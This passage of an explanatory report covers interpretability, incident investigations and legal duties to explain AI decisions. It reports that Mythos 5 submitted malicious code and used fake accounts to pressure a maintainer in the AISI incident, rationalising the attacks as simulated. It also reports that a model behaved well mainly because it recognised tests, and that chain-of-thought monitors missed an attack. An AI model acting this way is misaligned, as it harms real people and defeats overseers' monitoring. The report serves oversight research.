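Anthropic considers its internal evidence inconclusive on its own. It trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the replays deserve more weight than either in explaining why a model acted. They compare the model's actions under conditions that differ in a known way, so errors by the automated grader matter less. A readout shows at most that an idea was present, but it can help investigators choose what to change next. For example, if a readout suggests that the model registered a real payment page, they could edit that part of its internal state and replay the scene.

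### The UK investigation

A separate incident led to an investigation outside the company. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No harm resulted. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team discovered the problem when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems.

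Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling it the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the attack rate.

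In Anthropic's replays, by contrast, a flat statement did stop Mythos 5. The two results may not conflict, because the scenarios differed in their targets, instructions and kind of statement. A replay can show which facts mattered in one scenario, but the same facts may make no difference in another.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's simulations, but they said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. A reliable readout of evaluation awareness would help settle this, but researchers do not yet have one.

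Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other developers' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated, and they warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. For example, when Anthropic ran its new chain-of-thought monitors on the session from its PyPI incident, they missed the attack because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

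### How much does a developer need to understand?

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team used to aim for something close to a complete account of how a model works. Its December 2025 strategy, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, replaces that aim with work on narrower problems where researchers can measure progress. Each project needs a proxy task, an objective test whose solution would bring a safety goal closer. Under the strategy, researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the chain of thought, and develop more complex ones only if those fail.

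The team drew this lesson partly from its work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reconstruct internal states more accurately, without knowing what that accuracy would be useful for. The team predicted that probes built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this prediction largely failed when tested.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the approach. The model had stopped misbehaving on the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising them. When researchers steered it away from evaluation awareness, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They could make the tests informative again with this simple edit, without a full account of how the model recognised them. The 8% is a good estimate only if the edit reduced evaluation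 awareness without otherwise changing the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 was more exploratory. The auditors began with vague ideas about strange behaviour, read the descriptions for possible explanations, and then tested these with more resource-intensive methods. A proxy task might not have led them to the faulty training data, because at first nobody knew what to measure. DeepMind's strategy also allows exploratory work, but recommends a time limit and a proxy task to validate the findings.

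### METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence

An audit can find a problem without being able to show that there are no others. That limit matters for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which claims that, given the company's alignment assessment, its models are unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

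METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. One successful lead was enough to find the faulty training data in Opus 4.6, but to rule out a hidden goal, a developer would have to know how often its methods miss one. Experiments on planted goals give only a rough idea of that. The reassurance from limited abilities will also weaken as models improve.

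Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report. Their review was fairly light, as they worked only from the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions.

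## Medical triage, hiring, driving and the legal duty to explain

A developer investigating an incident can replay it many times with one fact changed, but a nurse, a recruiter or a rejected applicant usually sees only one decision and, at best, the reasons the model wrote for it. Researchers have begun to test whether a model's internal states can be used to expose or correct its mistakes in such settings.

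### Hazards that a probe finds and the model misses

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 400 short medical cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that someone needed to act on. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, covering dangers such as drug interactions, overdoses in children and emergencies in pregnancy. The other 200 were real, de-identified messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign.

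One of the models was Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from 2024. The team searched its replies for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". By this count, the model caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases (16%). Yet a linear probe on its internal states separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap, the difference between what researchers can decode from a model's internal states and what the model acts on in its replies. They put it at 53 percentage points.

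That figure comes from subtracting 45.1% from 98.2%, but the 98.2% is an AUROC, not the share of hazards caught. Using the probe's accuracy is fairer. The probe was right in 385 of the 400 cases, so even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%. The gap is then at least 44 points.

The phrase list accounts for much of the remaining gap. Qwen often told the care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider, but the list didn't include this as advice to act. With a refined list, the team counted 105 hazards caught, or 73%. About half of the 79 replies originally counted as misses had therefore recommended action, and the corrected gap is about 17 points.

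The probe may also have learned where the cases came from. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. Suppose a detector can only tell a physician's prose from a patient's and treats all the physician's cases as hazards. If we draw one hazard and one benign case at random, there are three possible outcomes:

- In 67% of pairs, only the hazard is physician-written, and the detector ranks the pair correctly.
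- In 30%, both cases come from the same source, and the detector has to guess.
- In 2%, only the benign case is physician-written, and the detector ranks the pair wrongly.

A classifier that uses only the source, with no medical information, has an AUROC of 0.67 + 0.30/2, or about 0.83. Source alone can't explain the probe's score of 0.98, but it could explain a large part of it. Testing the probe separately on each source would have shown how much, but Basu and colleagues report no such test. They also report none of the usual probe controls, such as random labels or an untrained network.

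The probe already scored 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the states reflect little more than which words are in the message. It could therefore be responding to words like "overdose" rather than to a judgement the model had reached. The real messages include only 12 hazards, too few to show how well the probe would work in a clinic. Even if it caught all 12, its true detection rate could be as low as 76%, according to the method the team used to calculate its margins of error.

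The team also applied the logit lens at the end of the prompt and tracked six tokens: "911", "emergency", "ambulance", "urgent", "danger" and "hospital". In the last layer, their average rank was 16,370 for missed hazards and 13,380 for caught ones, in a vocabulary of 152,064. Only one of the 65 caught hazards had any of the six tokens in the top 100. But at the last layer the logit lens gives the model's prediction for the first word of its reply, and few replies begin with a word like "ambulance". The tokens ranked almost as low when the model recommended urgent care, so their low rank doesn't show that it had overlooked a hazard. Six words are also a small sample, and the logit lens can miss information at earlier layers.

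### Knowing the risk and deciding what to do

A model can estimate a risk correctly and still make the wrong recommendation. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) argues that triage is a decision problem as well as a prediction problem, because someone has to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. If *M* is the harm of missing an emergency and *F* the harm of a false alarm, the least harmful policy is to refer a patient when:

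probability of an emergency > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a false alarm, patients should be referred when their chance of an emergency is above 10%, but the threshold rises to 50% if the two errors are equally bad. A patient with a 30% chance should be referred under the first weighting but not the second. Hospital protocols for strokes and sepsis deliberately accept false alarms because missing an emergency is worse, but a model's prompt generally doesn't include this weighting. Some of Qwen's misses may therefore reflect a threshold that physicians would consider too high. If so, adding the weighting to the prompt might help more than editing the model's internal states.

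Two other studies report similar gaps, with weaker evidence that the model had the knowledge. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), which also used Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe for danger was only 64.5% accurate. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared the reasoning and decisions of leading models on cancer cases. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not reflect it. A model that lists the right treatment among several options may not know which one is right. A small gap is also not always a sign of good decisions, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap but committed to an action more readily than other models, often to the wrong one.

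### Four attempts to correct the misses

Basu and colleagues then tried to turn the information in the internal states into better replies. They used four methods:

1. In Steerling-8B, the model with a built-in layer of human-readable concepts, they changed the values of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard.
2. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on one middle layer and raised the 20 features most associated with hazards.
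3. At layer 22 of Qwen, which they chose with the logit lens, they added the difference between the average states for caught and missed hazards. They call this activation patching, but it is a form of steering.
4. At layer 23, where the probe worked best, they added the same kind of difference, which they call a truthfulness separator vector.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
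|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Qwen: layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen: layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
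| Qwen: layer 23, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Qwen: layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

The Steerling rows cover only the physician's cases. Setting concepts to zero was the most effective of the fixed settings, which is odd if the concepts help the model recognise hazards, and random concepts worked about as well. But Steerling could barely tell hazards from benign cases to begin with. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the benign cases.

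Basu and colleagues suggest that the sparse autoencoder edit had no effect because later layers compensated for it. The edit may also have been too weak or faulty. Even a random direction at layer 23 changed the result for 14 of the 144 hazards, but this edit changed none at either strength. The team did not show that the same kind of edit could change any reply.

Strong steering at layer 23 did best, catching a net 15 more hazards. That result may be too favourable, because the team built the direction from the same cases it used to test the steering. The team also ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength, although a random direction at half the strength did more harm than good. The counts cover only hazards, so they don't show how many more benign messages the steered model would flag. Since about half of the 79 "misses" already recommended action, some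 of the corrections may be changes of wording, from "the patient's provider" to "your provider".

The team concludes that the gap may be a fundamental property of language models. The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because it tested two small models, edited Qwen at only one layer at a time, and may have overstated what Qwen encoded. It is good evidence for the narrower claim that a probe's high score doesn't guarantee that its builders can use the same information to correct the model.

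### Résumés that differ only in a name

An edit to internal states worked much better in a study of hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a race and gender. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate, and in simple tests this kept differences in interview rates close to zero.

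The differences returned when the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description had little effect.

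GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they screened résumés by answering only yes or no. Asking for a chain of thought first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in any explanation. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name, and found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning.

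This is a hint experiment with a cue that occurs in real life. Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall difference of 10 to 11 points. A recruiter who read every explanation would have found only neutral reasons. Comparing matched résumés revealed the bias without access to internal states.

To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks found a direction *u* for race and another for gender by comparing average internal states on a separate set of invented examples. They then moved every state to a neutral point *b*, halfway between the averages of the two groups:

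*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h* − *b*) *u*

In the lending example, *u* is (0, 1) for the postcode. The postcode is 1 for the North and 0 for the South, so *b* is 0.5. The edit changes (52, 1) to (52, 0.5) and (41, 0) to (41, 0.5), which makes the postcodes identical and leaves the incomes unchanged.

The edit was applied at every layer and word position of four open models, and it reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned alumni groups of historically Black or mostly White universities, even though the directions came from explicit signals of race. General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation, because average acceptance rates in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points and scores on MMLU exam questions fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

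Removing an unwanted influence may be easier than making a model use information it has ignored. Karvonen and Marks also edited all layers, which left fewer places where the model could restore the information, and they needed only to change an average rather than correct particular decisions. Their success is consistent with the failures in triage, but shows that those failures aren't a general limit on editing internal states. However, they checked the stated reasoning in commercial models and tested the edit in open ones, so they didn't show both results in any single model.

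### When a car's stated plan differs from its path

In driving, an observer can compare the model's stated reasoning with what it does next. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, tested Alpamayo-R1-10B, an open Nvidia model that writes an explanation and plans a path for the car. Separate parts of the model produce the text and the path, so the design doesn't force them to agree. The team ran the model three times on each of 100 video clips.

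When the text said the car would stop, the planned path kept it moving in 37.9% of cases. Statements about keeping to a lane or moving slightly sideways always matched the path. The team counted a stop only if the car's final speed was below 0.5 metres per second, so a car still braking at the end of the planned path would count as a mismatch. The study gives an average consistency of 48.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the lowest rate it gives for any single manoeuvre, 62.1%.

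Its headline result, an overall fidelity of 42.5%, says less about faithfulness than it seems to. It averages the match between stated and planned actions (49.6%) with a score for the objects named:

object score = objects named and present / objects named or relevant

If there is a car ahead, a car alongside and a pedestrian nearby, an explanation that names only the car ahead scores 1/3. Yet that explanation would be perfectly faithful if the car ahead was the only reason for braking. The text omitted a nearby pedestrian in 94 of 282 runs, but the model may still have detected the pedestrian and planned a safe path. Ruling this out would have required examining the path or the model's internal states.

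The team then blurred the camera images and covered a tenth of the picture. The path changed but the explanation stayed the same in 38 of 265 runs (14.3%), which Mayumu and colleagues call silent failures. Both changed in another 221 runs, which the team counts as faithful. But when the images were left unchanged, a new random seed alone changed the explanation in 88 of the 100 clips. Many of the changes in those 221 runs could therefore be due to chance, as could some of the silent failures.

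The mismatches between text and path are the most useful result for oversight because software can detect them before the car moves, even when their cause is unknown. For example, it can check whether the planned speed matches a stop described in the text. Mayumu and colleagues propose a separate monitor for such checks, with fixed safety rules as a fallback. The checks can't catch a case where the text and the path agree but neither accounts for a pedestrian.

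### Recognising a dangerous request

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) used the J-lens to look for a similar mismatch between recognising danger and acting on it. They gave six small models 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones with alarming wording. At the point just before each reply, they counted how many of the lens's top 100 words at each layer were on a list of 170 words about risk, illegality and refusal. The recognition score is the AUROC of this count for separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

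| Model | Recognition score | Replies graded harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusals removed | 0.593 | 90.4% |

As in the triage study, a large part of the second row's apparent gap between detecting danger and refusing to help may come from how the researchers scored the output. This model's training penalised unnecessary refusals, so its replies state that the request is illegal and then suggest a safe alternative. Prosvirnin and colleagues think the automatic grader misclassified these longer replies as harmful help.

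The last row is ambiguous too, because the word list includes words about refusing and this model was edited to remove its tendency to refuse. The low score may reflect the loss of that tendency rather than a loss of the ability to recognise danger. Earlier research cited in the paper found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

The team also used the score to check compressed versions of the models, which store each weight with fewer bits. Compression to eight bits hardly changed recognition. Compression to four bits lowered it by 0.041 in the smallest model but raised it by 0.086 in the model with refusals removed, perhaps because compression weakened the edit that removed them. Prosvirnin and colleagues describe their measures as correlational and recommend further tests of a model's behaviour even if the model passes this check. The score can serve as a quick warning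 that an update has changed something without having to explain any particular reply.

### When most alarms are false

Since editing Qwen corrected so few errors, Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person. How well this would work depends on how common hazards are. Let sensitivity be the share of hazards a detector catches and specificity the share of benign cases it correctly passes. Then:

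share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × base rate / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The table applies this to a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% and a million cases.

| Base rate of hazards | Hazards caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36%, as in all 400 test cases | 342,000 | 32,000 | 91% |
| 6%, as in the real messages | 57,000 | 47,000 | 55% |
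| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

The detector is equally good in each row, but the share of its alarms that are correct differs greatly. Qwen's own replies to the real messages were far less reliable. It flagged 21 messages, of which only 3 were hazards. Steerling flagged 66, of which 4 (6%) were hazards. Hazards made up the same share of all the real messages, so a message Steerling flagged was no more likely to be a hazard than one picked at random.

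A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Each alarm from a detector this good multiplies the odds of a hazard by 0.95/0.05, or 19. At a base rate of 6%, two alarms are correct 96% of the time, although requiring both lowers the share of hazards caught to about 90%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, even two alarms are correct only 3.5% of the time. Two probes on the same model, or a probe and a monitor that read the same text, probably share many errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

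Whether 55% is good enough depends on what people do with an alarm. A nurse who reads 104 flagged messages to find 57 patients in danger is using the time well, but an employer who rejected every applicant flagged as dishonest would treat nearly half of them unfairly.

### What European law requires

People affected by automated decisions in the European Union already have a right to an explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22) concerned a woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. When she asked the company that assessed her how it had done so, it gave her information that showed her credit as very good.

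The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles her to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It must make clear to her which of her personal data the system used. The Court added that it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company can't refuse simply because its method is a trade secret. It must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

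The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement of faithfulness, although the Court doesn't use that term. A plausible letter that misstates how the system reached its result would not meet this requirement.

Under the EU's AI Act, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. This right applies when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. European consumer groups say these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively (BEUC, 2026, *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*).

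The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the duty of human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice malfunctions, interpret output, and override or stop the systems. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The article mentions interpretation tools but doesn't require anyone to read a system's internal states.

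These provisions have different starting dates because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus changed the timetable in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14, apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* makes no exception for it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

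### Evidence that could meet these duties

The Court's suggestion about different data matches the test of dependence in the lending example. The lender can rerun applicant C's form with an income of 30,000 and report that the decision changes to approval. If the system is a language model, the lender should run each version many times and report how often the decision changes. This tests the system the lender used, and the applicant can understand the result.

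A truthful statement about income could still hide the effect of the postcode, so the lender also has to vary the other entries. Varying them one at a time can miss factors that matter only in combination. Some influences, such as race inferred from the name of a university, have no entry to change. In that case, an auditor could use an edit like Karvonen and Marks's to neutralise the inferred characteristic and count how many decisions change. The count would be evidence about the system as a whole, but a candidate whose own result stays the same might learn nothing from it, even if the employer's interview rates are biased.

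A chain of thought is short and easy to understand but, as in the hiring study, may not show which factors the model used. A lender could use it as a first draft and keep only the reasons it confirms by testing the model on altered application forms. A probe or a J-lens readout can only suggest further factors to test.

Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which interpretability alone can't provide. If staff approve 99% of a model's recommendations without reading the file, the lender's records will show this better than any probe.

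Basu and colleagues argue that, under Article 14, regulators should require evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors. This is a sensible test of whether a tool belongs in human oversight. But an overseer who can't correct the model's internals can still override the model if the monitor's error rates on real cases are known and it doesn't raise more alarms than the overseer can read.

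### Models built to be interpretable

If explanations added afterwards are hard to verify, organisations could use models that don't need them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and users don't know which. Rudin also disputes that complex models are always more accurate. On tables of data with meaningful variables, such as age and number of past convictions, short rules often predict about as well as complex models.

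The argument is strong for the lender, because using a language model just to apply an income limit adds ways to go wrong without adding accuracy. It is harder to apply to a patient's message, which could describe an emergency in countless ways, because no short rule can process free text as well as a language model.

Madsen and colleagues answer that developers can make language models interpretable too, by building in readable concepts as in Steerling-8B. In their experiments, this design reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow as the models got larger. They argue that explanations of ordinary models are unreliable because training never rewarded explanations for matching the computation. Their definition requires that an explanation predict the effect of changing a concept, and that the concept's label accurately describe what it contains.

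The second requirement is harder to meet. Madsen and colleagues describe a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. In the lender's case, a concept labelled "low income" might also carry information about the applicant's postcode. The concept's reported contribution to the decision would be exactly right, and removing the concept would have exactly the predicted effect, but the applicant would never learn that the postcode mattered. The layers that activate the concept are also as opaque as those in any other transformer, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim to make the whole model transparent.

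In the triage results, changing Steerling's hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones, which is a warning about this approach. Some edits pushed concepts beyond any value the model had produced, which Madsen and colleagues' definition doesn't allow. But edits based on values from correctly caught hazards also lost more hazards (24) than they corrected (19). The concepts may fit triage poorly, because Madsen and colleagues drew them from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, although Basu and colleagues describe them as medical. These results aren't evidence against Rudin's short rules, which contain no hidden computation to steer.

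A compromise is to use a language model only to extract facts from the text and let a published rule make the decision. The model would copy the income from a payslip or list the symptoms in a patient's message, and the lender's limit or the hospital's protocol would then determine the outcome. The model could still misread the message, but a nurse can check the list of symptoms against the patient's words.
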